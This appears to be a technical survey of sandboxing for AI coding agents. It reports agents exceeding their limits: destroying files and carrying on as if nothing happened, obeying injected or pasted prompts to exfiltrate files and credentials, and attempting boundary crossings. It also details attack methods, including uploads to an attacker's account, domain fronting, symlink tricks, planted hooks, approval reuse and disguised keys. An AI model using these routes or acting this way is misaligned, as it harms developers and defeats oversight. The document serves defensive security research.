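An editor could be more cautious with tasks the agent wrote than with tasks the developer wrote, if it could tell them apart. File ownership doesn't help, because the agent and the developer use the same account. Git history is also unreliable, because an agent often commits under the developer's name.

Agent logs provide only part of the answer, because they may show that a script ran without showing which files it changed.

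A file system can keep a fuller record because every change passes through it. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built one for this purpose, called YoloFS, and describe it in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. It keeps a journal of every file that the agent's commands create, change, delete or rename, including changes by scripts and their child processes.

Such a record would prevent delayed execution only if editors, Git and build tools consulted it before running anything. It would also become less useful as the project changed, because a developer may edit a script that the agent started, or a compiler may combine source code from both into one program. In a project where the agent writes most of the code, a warning about agent-written files would appear at nearly every build.

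### Reviewing the folder before using it

Docker advises users to treat files that an agent has changed in a sandbox like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. The developer has to review the changes before committing, pushing, building the project or opening it in an editor, since any of these can run code the agent wrote.

Developers usually review changes with `git diff`, which compares tracked files with Git's record of them. Git doesn't track the contents of `.git`, so a new hook won't appear in the diff, and Docker tells users to list the hooks folder separately. Plain `git diff` also leaves out new files that haven't been added to Git and files that the project tells Git to ignore. Virtual environments are usually ignored, so a replaced Python interpreter inside one wouldn't appear either.

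Using Git to review the agent's changes can also be dangerous. When Docker shares the project folder directly, the agent can write anywhere in it, presumably including `.git/config`. If the agent has set a program as a diff driver there, running `git diff` could start that program before the developer has reviewed anything.

With Docker's clone mode, fetching the agent's commits doesn't install hooks or change the host's Git settings. The developer can therefore compare the fetched branch with their own and see every file that a merge would change.

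OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to start from a separate branch with no uncommitted changes, commit often, and treat the result like any other pull request, including running checks on it. If those checks include the project's tests, the developer should read the changes first or run the tests in a sandbox, because the agent may have rewritten the tests.

### When changing the file is the agent's job

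Suppose a project's tests fail because their setup script looks for a database that no longer exists. The agent edits the script at the developer's request, and the developer then runs `npm test` in an ordinary terminal to check the fix.

The script can't be on a protected list, because then the agent couldn't do what the developer asked. A rule that checks contents wouldn't flag anything unusual in it, and the developer already knows what a record of authorship would show. A successful test run inside the sandbox doesn't prove the script is safe either, since a program can often detect a sandbox and behave differently outside it.

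The remaining options are to read the change or to confine the developer's own test run. Developers take a similar risk whenever they run a colleague's code, but an agent can produce far more changes in a day, and a single hostile web page could have influenced any of them.

### Deleting and overwriting permitted files

Delayed execution isn't the only danger, because a sandboxed command can also destroy uncommitted work in the project folder.

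The protection Claude Code provides depends on the permission mode. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, it also runs `rm`, `mv` and `sed` without asking, as long as they affect only ordinary paths in the project. These commands can delete, replace or rewrite files. In auto mode, the classifier is supposed to block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Before a command that might discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself checks for such work with `git status` and passes the result to the classifier.

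Claude Code also saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts and can restore earlier versions of files that the agent's editing tools changed. Anthropic warns that checkpoints don't track changes made by shell commands. They also usually miss edits by subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task, and they skip symbolic and hard links. Claude Code keeps the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days.

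In auto mode, the undo feature's checkpoints usually cover ordinary edits in the project, which skip the classifier. Checkpoints don't cover changes made by shell commands, but the classifier generally reviews those commands. The mode that accepts edits offers less protection, because an `rm` inside the project folder runs without a prompt or a classifier check, and the undo feature can't restore the file. Anthropic says that checkpoints don't replace version control.

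### What 290 reports of misuse describe

Zhong and colleagues studied how agents damage files by collecting 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of software flaws. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

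Among the incidents and attacks, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. The harm reached outside the project in 42% of cases, and in the other 58% it stayed in the project folder, where a typical sandbox lets the agent write.

In 40% of the reports that showed whether recovery was possible, the losses were at least partly permanent. In another 29%, the damage took substantial effort to repair, and in 31% it was easy to reverse, for instance with Git. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

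These percentages don't show how often agents lose files, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a mistake they reversed in a minute. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its work. Still, the reports are good evidence that Git alone doesn't prevent permanent loss. Git doesn't save uncommitted work, ignored files or anything outside the repository. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an unconfined agent can delete.

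### How YoloFS delays and reverses changes

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Suppose an agent runs a cleanup script that unexpectedly deletes the project's documentation:

1. YoloFS marks the documentation as deleted in the agent's view of the disk but leaves the real files alone. If the script changes another file, YoloFS changes a copy.
2. It records each change in the journal, together with what was at that path before.
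3. When the script finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the changes.
4. The agent notices the deletion and returns to the previous snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes so that the user can inspect them.
5. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either applies them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't make this decision.

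Holding changes back in this way is called staging. Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so when a program tries to open a sensitive file, YoloFS blocks the program until the user answers a prompt that shows the path and the operation.

Staging also prevents delayed execution until the user applies the agent's changes. The developer's editor still reads the old files, so it can't run a task that the agent has added. The list of changes would include a new Git hook or a replaced interpreter, both of which `git diff` would miss. Once the user accepts the changes, other programs on the host can run the changed files as usual.

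To test self-correction, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in 10. With YoloFS, the changes were only staged, so the real files survived in all 11 tasks, and Claude noticed and reversed the damage in 8.

In the other three, Claude saw the changes but considered them normal. One deployment script, for example, copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. A user could still have rejected these changes, but the test used an automated driver instead of a person, so we can't tell from it whether a user would have noticed. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to notice than in a real project. Newer models might do better with or without YoloFS.

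The researchers also tested 112 routine operations, such as copying or deleting a single file. Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of them and needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task. Without YoloFS, it completed 98% and needed 0.9. Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4, so Claude Code with YoloFS interrupted the user less often than Claude Code alone, but not less often than Codex.

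Speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. Reading and writing large files took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system. In a longer test that built the Linux kernel and applied a series of changes to it, the main delay was an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to apply more than 100,000 files to the real disk. Few developers would read a list of that many files, so for a large build the final review would need to separate the compiler's output from the files the agent changed directly.

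## What can pass through permitted networks, package tools and local services?

Once a private key has been copied off the machine, a developer can't undo the leak the way they could restore a deleted file from a snapshot. Confining an agent's writes to one folder does little to prevent such a leak, because its commands can usually read files far outside that folder and most projects need some network access, if only to install packages.

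### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Under the typical sandbox policy, a hostile test script can read the developer's Amazon keys but can't send them to its author. If the user approves even one site that accepts uploads, the script could send any file it can read through that site. The danger of approving a site therefore depends on what the agent's commands can read, but users can't see that in a prompt that names only the site.

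A command that can reach the whole internet can also download a program that nobody has reviewed and run it immediately, with permission to read most of the disk.

Loosening the file limits can undo the network limits through shell startup files and through the folders where the shell looks for programs. Anthropic also warns Claude Code's users against letting sandboxed commands write to those folders. A command could replace a program there, and the developer could later run it in an ordinary terminal, where no proxy checks its connections.

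### An upload to an approved address

Claude Cowork leaked data this way when it ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Its network proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because the product can't work without that API. An outside report showed Anthropic that an attacker could steal files using this permission alone.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

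Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that checks requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards a request only if it carries the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so requests using an attacker's key are rejected. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

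Checking the account is a much better test than checking the address, but few companies are as well placed to do it as Anthropic, which runs both the product and the service and knows which token is legitimate. A developer's commands may use a dozen services, each with its own kind of login, and someone would have to write a check for each. A hostile program that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably also bypass a proxy running inside it.

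### What a permitted domain grants

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function anyone can reach there. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

Approving `github.com` so that the agent can download code also allows anything with a GitHub account to create a public repository or post a comment from the developer's machine, and a hostile command can include credentials for an attacker's account. Package registries both supply existing packages and accept new ones. Cursor's default list of permitted sites includes GitHub and the main registries, so these functions are available before the user has approved anything.

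An allowlist can also fail to restrict destinations, because Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the hostname that the command gives it. Some hosting networks serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses, so a command may be able to give the proxy an approved site's hostname while its encrypted request goes to another site. Anthropic's documentation warns that this technique, called domain fronting, could let sandboxed code reach hosts outside the list.

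For users who need more protection, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Programs in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, or their connections will fail. According to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), GitHub added a setting for this to its command-line agent on 27 November.

A decrypting proxy can distinguish downloads from uploads, so an administrator could allow only downloads from a package registry. But the proxy also has access to every password that passes through it, and it can't reliably detect secrets, because a command can encode a key before sending it.

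Logs are a poor substitute for blocking. Anthropic points out that when a hostile tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised request. It therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### The request that a user pasted

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, an employee pasted in a prompt that told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Limiting either file access or outgoing traffic would have stopped that attack. Limiting file access would have been more dependable, because an attacker who guessed which sites the victim allowed could have had the credentials sent to one of them, as in the Cowork case.

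Limits on file access wouldn't have protected the Cowork user, however, because the stolen files were the ones Claude was supposed to work on. A developer can usually hide keys from an agent, but not the code it has to edit. If that code is confidential, protecting it depends on controlling where it can be sent.

After the exercise, researchers shared the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, and the researchers added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

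### Installing packages runs other people's code

Installing one JavaScript package can bring in hundreds more, because each package can require others. Some run a script during installation, and the rest run when the project or its tests load them. Hardly anyone reads all this code. It can do anything the developer can unless it runs in a command sandbox, and even there it can read most of the disk and contact the package registry.

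Package managers can record the exact version and fingerprint of every package in a lock file, and a later installation fails if a package has changed. This helps against tampering after the project has adopted a package, but it doesn't stop a package that was malicious from the start or prevent an agent from adding a new one.

Agents increasingly choose packages themselves, and other people can influence their choices. SentinelOne's *When Your AI Coding Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* describes how a marketplace plugin could steer Claude Code's choice of dependencies. Inspecting a project beforehand may not reveal a problem. In July 2026, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reported a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN programme in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk.

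Anthropic adds that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source code protect only against hostile code. Even with all three measures in place, a package's documentation can contain instructions aimed at the agent.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin extends the agent, for example with hooks, MCP servers or skills (instructions that teach the model a task). Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a Claude Code plugin gets the user's full permissions. Components can also call one another, so a skill may invoke a command that runs a script, which then contacts a server. The user approved only the installation, not the individual steps.

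Plugins also change, and Red Hat notes that without a fixed version, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. Marketplaces, the catalogues from which agents install plugins, can therefore pin a plugin to a reviewed version. For a plugin in a Git repository, the pin is a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact version of the code. GitHub tells Copilot users that pinned installs are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which means the plugin's owner can't change what users get.

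AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that four agents did not keep this promise. They asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked which commit they had received. Git accepts several kinds of name in the same place, and whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make the pinned identifier lead to different code. The agent would install that code and report that it had honoured the pin. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's findings with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

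| Agent | Fix | Public record on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0; AIR verified it on 12 August | The changelog lists a check of pinned plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry found for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned; Google confirmed this on 4 August | Google has moved consumer users to another product |

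The flaw was another mismatch between a name and the object it referred to. One line of code repairs it, according to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026). With the repair, the agent checks which commit is in the folder after fetching the plugin, and stops unless it matches the pinned commit.

A marketplace can't fully make up for the absence of this check, because it has to happen in the agent. AIR says a marketplace could accept plugins only from hosts that refuse misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other hosts the agents support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which failed in a slightly different way. Plaskett observed in May that flaws in one agent often appeared in others because the vendors made similar design choices, and here all four left out the same check.

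AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because it requires no action from the victim. Automatic updates make that plausible. Copilot's command-line agent updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder, unless the user turns this off. Other marketplaces get automatic updates only if the user or an administrator asks for them. GitHub ignores such a request when it comes from a repository, so a hostile project can't turn them on.

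The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository. AIR argues that this is realistic, citing its earlier finding that attackers could take over the repositories behind 925 skills, which 134,000 agents used. AIR sells its own marketplace and says its customers were unaffected, so it benefits when people distrust other marketplaces. Its claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem is hard to reconcile with that earlier research, which concerned the same supply chain. The vendors' responses are better evidence that the flaw was real, since Anthropic confirmed to AIR that it had fixed the flaw and OpenAI publicly listed a fix.

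A working pin guarantees only that the user gets the code someone reviewed. The reviewer may have missed something, and the code may download more when it runs. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can also install a plugin from the output of a command run on the user's machine, and a commit hash does not determine what that command will output.

### Local services with more access

A confined command can sometimes get around its limits without internet access by getting another program on the same machine to act for it.

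The `docker` command creates containers by sending requests to the Docker daemon, a background service that normally runs with administrator rights on Linux. It sends these requests through a Unix socket, a file-system entry that local programs use to communicate. If a sandboxed command asks for a container with access to the host's files, the daemon can create one. The kernel checks the daemon's permissions, not the command's, so the command gains access to the host without breaking its own restrictions.

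In its documentation from May 2026, Anthropic says that letting Claude Code's sandboxed commands use Docker's socket would effectively give them access to the host. These commands can use a socket only if the user explicitly allows it. In WSL2, Linux programs can also start Windows programs through a socket, and those programs would run outside the Linux sandbox. Claude Code blocks that socket, so its sandboxed commands can't start Windows programs.

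A rule about a socket is as coarse as a rule about a domain. If it allows a command to list the running containers, it also allows the command to create one that includes the host's disk. Docker can run its daemon without administrator rights, but the daemon would still have the developer's own access, which the sandbox was supposed to withhold.

Blocking the Docker socket also stops Docker from working, and excluding Docker commands from the sandbox, as Anthropic suggests, restores the access that the block removed. Docker Sandboxes avoids this choice by running a separate Docker daemon inside a virtual machine. Through that daemon, the agent can reach only what is already in the virtual machine, including any folder the user has shared.

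### What each defence leaves open

The table applies five defences to the problems above. The entries follow from how each defence works, not from tests.

| Defence | Upload to an attacker's account at an approved site | Pasted request for cloud keys | Hostile package | Request to the Docker daemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep credentials out of reach | Doesn't protect working files | Stops it | Protects only the credentials | Helps only if the credentials aren't on the host |
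| Tie requests to the user's account | Stops it | Stops it only at sites with this check | Limits where the package can send data | Doesn't help |
| Use a package mirror | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Stops it if the mirror doesn't carry the package | Doesn't help |
| Block local sockets | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Keeps the package from using the daemon | Stops it |
| Separate secrets from network access | Stops it if the project counts as secret | Stops it | Prevents theft during installation | Doesn't help |

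Credentials are a common target. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers research on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The demonstrated attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI both stole credentials. All three vendors released mitigations.

Keeping a credential secret doesn't prevent its misuse, though. A command that holds only Claude Code's placeholder for a token can still do anything the real token allows at the approved site, which may include deleting a repository. Tokens with few permissions and short lifetimes reduce the damage.

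Tying requests to the user's account has a similar weakness, because an attacker may need only that account. A hostile command could publish private code in a public repository under the developer's name, and a proxy that checked only the account would allow it. To prevent this, the proxy would also have to check what the request does.

A package mirror is a server on which a company keeps copies of the packages its developers may use. If the sandbox can contact the mirror but not the public registry, commands can't use the registry's upload functions. The company can also hold back new releases for a few days in case someone else discovers malicious ones first. The wait also delays security fixes, and the mirror will still distribute a malicious package that nobody has detected. Plugins that the agent fetches directly from Git bypass the mirror.

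The agent can separate secrets from network access by working in two stages. It first installs packages with the network on and no secrets present, then runs the tests with the network off and the secrets available. A hostile package installed in the first stage can still run during the tests, when it could hide a secret in a project file and send it out the next time the network is on. The user can prevent this by discarding the environment after the tests and reviewing any files worth keeping.

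Some tasks can't be divided this way. Deploying a website and pushing code to a private repository both require a credential and a network connection at the same time. The user can limit the credential to one site and a few actions, but the agent can still misuse those actions.

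## The case for checking the real target of every request, and a test of the designs

Under the first three views, the agent has some direct access, whether to the developer's disk, a shared folder or an approved website, with limits on how it can use that access. Under the fourth, the agent should have almost no direct access. Instead, it sends each request to a broker, which applies the policy to the request's real target.

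Earlier sections used individual checks from Commey's Mac broker. The full design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, was published in October 2026. It assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the agent program and any code the agent writes, and may have prepared the project folder in advance. A design that withstands this attacker also withstands a careless model, and nobody has to estimate how often prompt injection succeeds.

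### The cell and the broker

The agent runs in a cell, a kernel sandbox much stricter than the command sandboxes described earlier. A process in the cell can load its own program code, read its signing key and connect to the broker through one local socket. It can't open the project's files, use the network or start another program. It can, however, see whether a file exists elsewhere on the disk and how large it is.

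The agent cannot read its own project folder directly, because project folders often hold secrets and the broker can check only the reads that pass through it. Commey concedes that direct reading would be faster. The agent's exchanges with its model also go through the broker, as requests to an approved address.

The agent signs every request to prevent one agent from posing as another. This matters even on one machine, because any program running under the user's account can connect to the broker's socket. Each request also includes a short explanation of its purpose. The broker shows the explanation to the reviewer but ignores it when applying the policy, since a compromised agent can write anything in it.

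### One write, from request to record

Suppose the project contains a symbolic link called `editor` that points to the `.vscode` folder. The agent asks to write `editor/tasks.json`, which looks like an ordinary project file, but Visual Studio Code would treat it as a list of tasks to run.

1. **Authenticate.** The broker verifies the signature and rejects a request that is too old or that it has seen before.
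2. **Resolve.** It follows the link and finds that the real target is `.vscode/tasks.json`.
3. **Decide.** It compares the real target with its rules, which require approval for this file.
4. **Gate.** It holds the request and shows the reviewer the real path. If the reviewer agrees, the agent sends the request again with the approval's identifier.
5. **Execute.** It writes the file without following any links that have appeared since the check.
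6. **Record.** It logs the result. It has already logged the authorisation before the write, and if that first entry fails, it doesn't write the file.

Each log entry contains the broker's signature and a fingerprint of the previous entry, so edits to the log are detectable. Deleting entries from the end is detectable only if the agent or the operator has kept a receipt for one of the deleted entries.

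Most edits need no reviewer. The default policy has 26 path rules, and the broker allows any path inside the project folder that matches none of them. The rules require review for reads of likely credentials and for writes to files that other programs may run later. Writes to `.git` fail outright.

A compromised agent could try to bypass the rules by asking the broker to run a Python script that writes the file. The broker therefore translates the same rules into a Seatbelt profile for every program it starts. A running program can't request a review, so the kernel blocks any action the broker would have held for review. These programs also have no network access and can't start other programs.

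For web requests, the broker checks the host and port, repeats the check if the site redirects the request, and searches the outgoing data for strings that look like keys.

### What an approved commit covers

A commit is harder to approve than a file write because the command's text shows little about what the commit will contain. Suppose the agent fixes a typo, stages the fix (marks it for the next commit) and asks to run `git commit`. The broker holds the request and takes a fingerprint of the repository's state, including the current branch and the index, where Git lists the staged content. After the reviewer approves, the agent repeats the request, and the broker takes a second fingerprint and compares it with the first before running Git.

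An early version checked only that the agent's request matched the approved one. The agent could get approval to commit a typo fix, stage a backdoor, and then use the approval to commit both changes. Comparing the text of the two requests could not have caught this because they were identical. The approval has to cover what the reviewer examined, which in this case is the staged content.

Each approval also belongs to one agent, expires after ten minutes and works once. The broker rejects `git commit -a`, which commits whatever the tracked files contain at that moment, because the files could change after the review. The protection is weaker for merges, resets and rebases because the fingerprint omits other branches these commands may use. The broker's summary lists the command's arguments and folder but not the staged changes, so a reviewer who wants to see them has to look separately.

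The same weakness can cause trouble without an attacker. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code permission to run one exact commit command in a repository whose hook staged every changed file before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit the user had not meant to include. Wang then built a token that ties an approval to details of the request, such as the agent, session and exact command. The token stopped a subagent from using the main agent's approval, but it would have prevented only one of the nine bad commits, because in the other eight all of those details matched the approval. Commey's broker turns hooks off when it runs Git, so the hook in Wang's test would not have run.

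Even when an approval is tied to the right objects, the reviewer may not see everything the command will do. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 approval records with what the approved commands did. Forty records omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. General knowledge of each command reduced this to 17, and details from the project's own files reduced it to 13.

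When Zhang and colleagues tested a policy based on such predictions, it required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, even though the command had no unexpected kinds of effect in nine of them. Commands in Zero-Trust Agent Cells run under tight limits, so predicting their effects matters less, but the limits also break commands that legitimately need more access.

### Seventy-four attacks

Commey tested the design against 74 scripted attacks in a small Python project. The scripts replaced a compromised model, so the results did not depend on whether an injection succeeded against a model.

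The project had a `.env` file with a fake password and access key. A second agent's private folder and a home directory with a fake SSH key were outside the project. Every secret was a unique string. An attack counted as successful only if a separate check found that it had reached its goal, for example by finding a stolen string in a web service's log, a changed file outside the project or an unauthorised commit. For some of the delayed-execution attacks, the test simulated the developer by running `git status` or a planted Python interpreter after the session. For editor tasks and agent hooks, it checked only that the hostile content was in the file that the editor or agent would read.

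With no defence, all 74 attacks succeeded, which confirmed that each one worked. The table compares four other configurations:

- The tool allowlist rejects suspicious paths and permits only listed programs, Git commands and web hosts.
- The second configuration adds a command sandbox, in which programs can read the whole disk but write only in the project folder and a temporary folder, with no network access.
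- The third is the broker without the cell, which leaves the agent process unconfined.
- The fourth is the full design.

| Category | Attacks | Succeeded: allowlist | Succeeded: allowlist and sandbox | Succeeded: broker alone | Succeeded: full design | Held for review: full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Delayed execution | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
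| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12** | **2** | **14** |

The command sandbox stopped ten attacks that the allowlist missed. In most of them, a program tried to write outside the project folder or open its own connection. The sandbox stopped none of the delayed-execution attacks, whose files were all in the project folder.

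Both attacks that defeated the full design sent a disguised key to an approved web service, and the broker's search for known key formats missed it. Commey included these attacks to show the limit of the guarantee. The remedy, as described earlier, is to separate secrets from network access.

The outcome of the 14 held requests depends on the reviewer, who never answered them in the test. In a separate run without the approval requirement, 13 of the 14 attacks succeeded, so a reviewer who approved everything would have raised the losses from 2 to about 15, still far below 56. People rarely refuse a prompt, according to Anthropic's figures, so losses in practice could be nearer 15 than 2. The broker's prompts name the real target, which might help, but nobody has tested this with real reviewers.

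### Ten disclosed incidents

Ten of the attacks reproduce the mechanism of incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, but Commey did not run the affected products. The allowlist on its own stopped none of the ten.

| Mechanism | Products affected | Allowlist and sandbox | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Read-only" command with an option that writes files or runs code | Claude Code | Blocked | Blocked |
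| Git history command that rewrites the repository's settings | Codex | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Bare repository hidden in a project | Copilot CLI | Blocked | Held |
| Hostile file-system monitor (GitSpawn) | Seven agents | Blocked | Blocked |
| Git records in a folder not named `.git` | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Replaced Python interpreter | Cursor | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Editor task that runs when a folder opens | Antigravity | Succeeded | Held |
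| Hook in another agent's settings | Cursor | Succeeded | Held |
| Request to a privileged local service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Blocked | Blocked |
| Write through a symbolic link (GhostApproval) | Six assistants | Succeeded | Blocked |

The sandbox result for GitSpawn is more favourable than what happened in the real products, which ran Git outside their sandboxes.

### Removing one defence at a time

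Commey also removed defences from the full design to see which ones mattered.

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| Cell around the agent process | 10 |
| Path rules in the command sandbox | 7 |
| Applying the rules to the resolved path | 5 |
| Tying approvals to objects and repository state | 2 |
| Command sandbox | 2 |
| Restrictions on Git's options and settings | 1 |
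| Command sandbox and Git restrictions together | 5 |

The seven attacks in the third row used scripts to read or write sensitive files inside the project folder, so a sandbox that only blocks access outside the folder would miss them. In the last three rows, the sandbox and the restrictions on options each stop attacks that the other misses. The sandbox can't stop a hostile option from overwriting the repository's settings, because Git has to be able to write its own records, but the restrictions can. The sandbox does stop the repository-defined filters that the restrictions miss.

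A defence can also look useless because another one stops the same attack. In one attack, a script leaves behind a background process that replaces a folder with a symbolic link while the broker is reading a file through that folder. Opening one folder at a time and banning background processes both defend against this. The attack failed in all ten trials with either defence in place and succeeded in all ten with both removed.

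Ten failed attacks are statistically compatible with an attack success rate of up to about a quarter. The better reason to trust the defences is that each removes a step the attack needs. The trials covered only this kind of race.

### The cost in lost work

The allowlist and the command sandbox completed all 46 ordinary operations in the test and all seven longer workflows, with no prompts. The full design completed 43 of the operations, with eight prompts, and four of the workflows.

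The three failed operations were starting a second program from a script, creating a Python virtual environment, and reading the project's `.env` file from a Python program. Many web applications read that file every time they start. The failed workflows were setting up a virtual environment, a build that started another program, and an edit followed by `git commit -a`.

The ban on starting other programs is probably the most serious problem. The Python tests passed because they ran in one process. Presumably, `npm test` would fail because `npm` has to start the project's test script, and most compilers and build tools would fail too. Lifting the ban safely requires guaranteeing that every process a program starts, directly or indirectly, ends when the request does. Commey notes that a Linux feature called a cgroup provides this guarantee, but the prototype runs only on a Mac.

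Moving it to Linux would bring back the problem that Landlock can't protect a single file inside a writable folder. A supervisor like the one in *Sandlock* (2026), a Linux sandbox for agents' code, might solve this, because it can watch system calls and change the rules while a command runs. But Sandlock trusts the agent program, so a port would also have to confine that program.

Speed is a smaller concern. A request that does nothing takes 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to prevent the request from being reused. The programs in the test took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than without the design. A model usually needs seconds to produce its next request, so few users would notice. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run would hold up every other agent that shares it. The broker also searches the whole project for hard links before starting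 a program, and the test project was too small to show how long this takes in a large one.

No ordinary coding agent has run in a cell yet. Someone would first have to replace the agent's tools with calls to the broker.

These drawbacks would affect users all the time, although agents may seldom try to cross the boundary. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) exposed three agents to temptations such as a planted instruction and an overly powerful access token, with a simple gate blocking forbidden requests. The agents tried to cross the boundary in 5 of 90 steps. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate stopped them. The sample is small, and the planted instructions were far less persistent than a determined attacker would be.

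### Eight flaws in the defence itself

While building the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in the design's software. Seven were mismatches between a name and an object, which is the problem the design is meant to solve.

Two of the seven flaws let an agent reuse an approval after changing what it covered, either by redirecting a link or by staging other content. Three involved hard links, renamed folders and capital letters, as earlier sections described. In the sixth, the broker guarded only the last name in a path against links, a mistake CodeAnt AI's researchers also found in Claude Code. In the seventh, the broker copied file names into a sandbox profile's text without marking them as data, so a specially chosen name could add a rule that loosened the sandbox.

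The remaining flaw was that a setting meant to turn off external diff programs made every ordinary, harmless `git diff` fail. The test of ordinary work missed this because it used only Git's summary option.

Commey fixed all eight and added a test for each before the final run. The suite therefore includes attacks that would have succeeded against earlier versions of the design, and the score of 2 out of 74 applies only to the repaired version. Extending the suite kept turning up new mismatches, so an attack devised by someone else could well succeed.

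The trusted part of the software is only 3,164 lines of code, not counting libraries, and its author was looking for this kind of mistake. Vendors' programs are much larger, so they probably contain more undiscovered flaws of this kind.

One person designed both the defence and the attacks, with help from Claude and Codex on the software, the tests and the analysis, so any blind spot could affect both. The code is public, and a single script repeats the experiment on a Mac, but nobody else seems to have published a replication as of early December 2026.

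### Would a real product have lost 56?

The sandbox in the test only approximates commercial ones. It protects no files inside the project folder, whereas Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all protect at least some of Git's settings and their own. It also never prompts the user. A real product with its sandbox on would probably have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded against this configuration.

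Many users have less protection than the test assumed, though. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, confirms that Claude Code's sandbox is optional and finds that another agent, Pi, has none built in. For users without a sandbox, the allowlist's 66 losses may be the closer comparison.

The attack categories also favour the full design. Of the sandbox's 56 losses, 21 came from forged requests, misused approvals and direct action by the agent process. The first two categories test features that the simpler configurations don't have. In the third, the attacker controls the agent program itself, whereas prompt injection normally gives control only over the model's output. The gap is still very large in the other four categories, where the sandbox lost to 35 of 53 attacks and the full design lost to 2.

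### A related design, tested on real products

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) provides some of the evidence on real products that this experiment lacks. Li ran the command checkers of eight coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, and compared what they approved with what the shell then did. All eight approved commands in which a supposedly read-only tool wrote a file or started another program. The most permissive approved 47 of 55 such commands, and the strictest approved 9. In Codex, a command that matched one of the user's allow rules also ran without the read-only sandbox that would have contained it. Li reported the flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and has withheld the details while they prepare fixes.

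Li's own defence, ShellPlan, checks the real target of shell commands. It translates each command into a plan, checks the plan and then runs exactly that plan, so no second program can interpret the text differently. In trials with ten models, none of 90 attack runs succeeded, compared with 62 without a defence. The models completed 74 of 100 ordinary tasks, down from 93. Most of the loss was in the four smaller models, which were worse at finding another way to do a task after ShellPlan refused a command.

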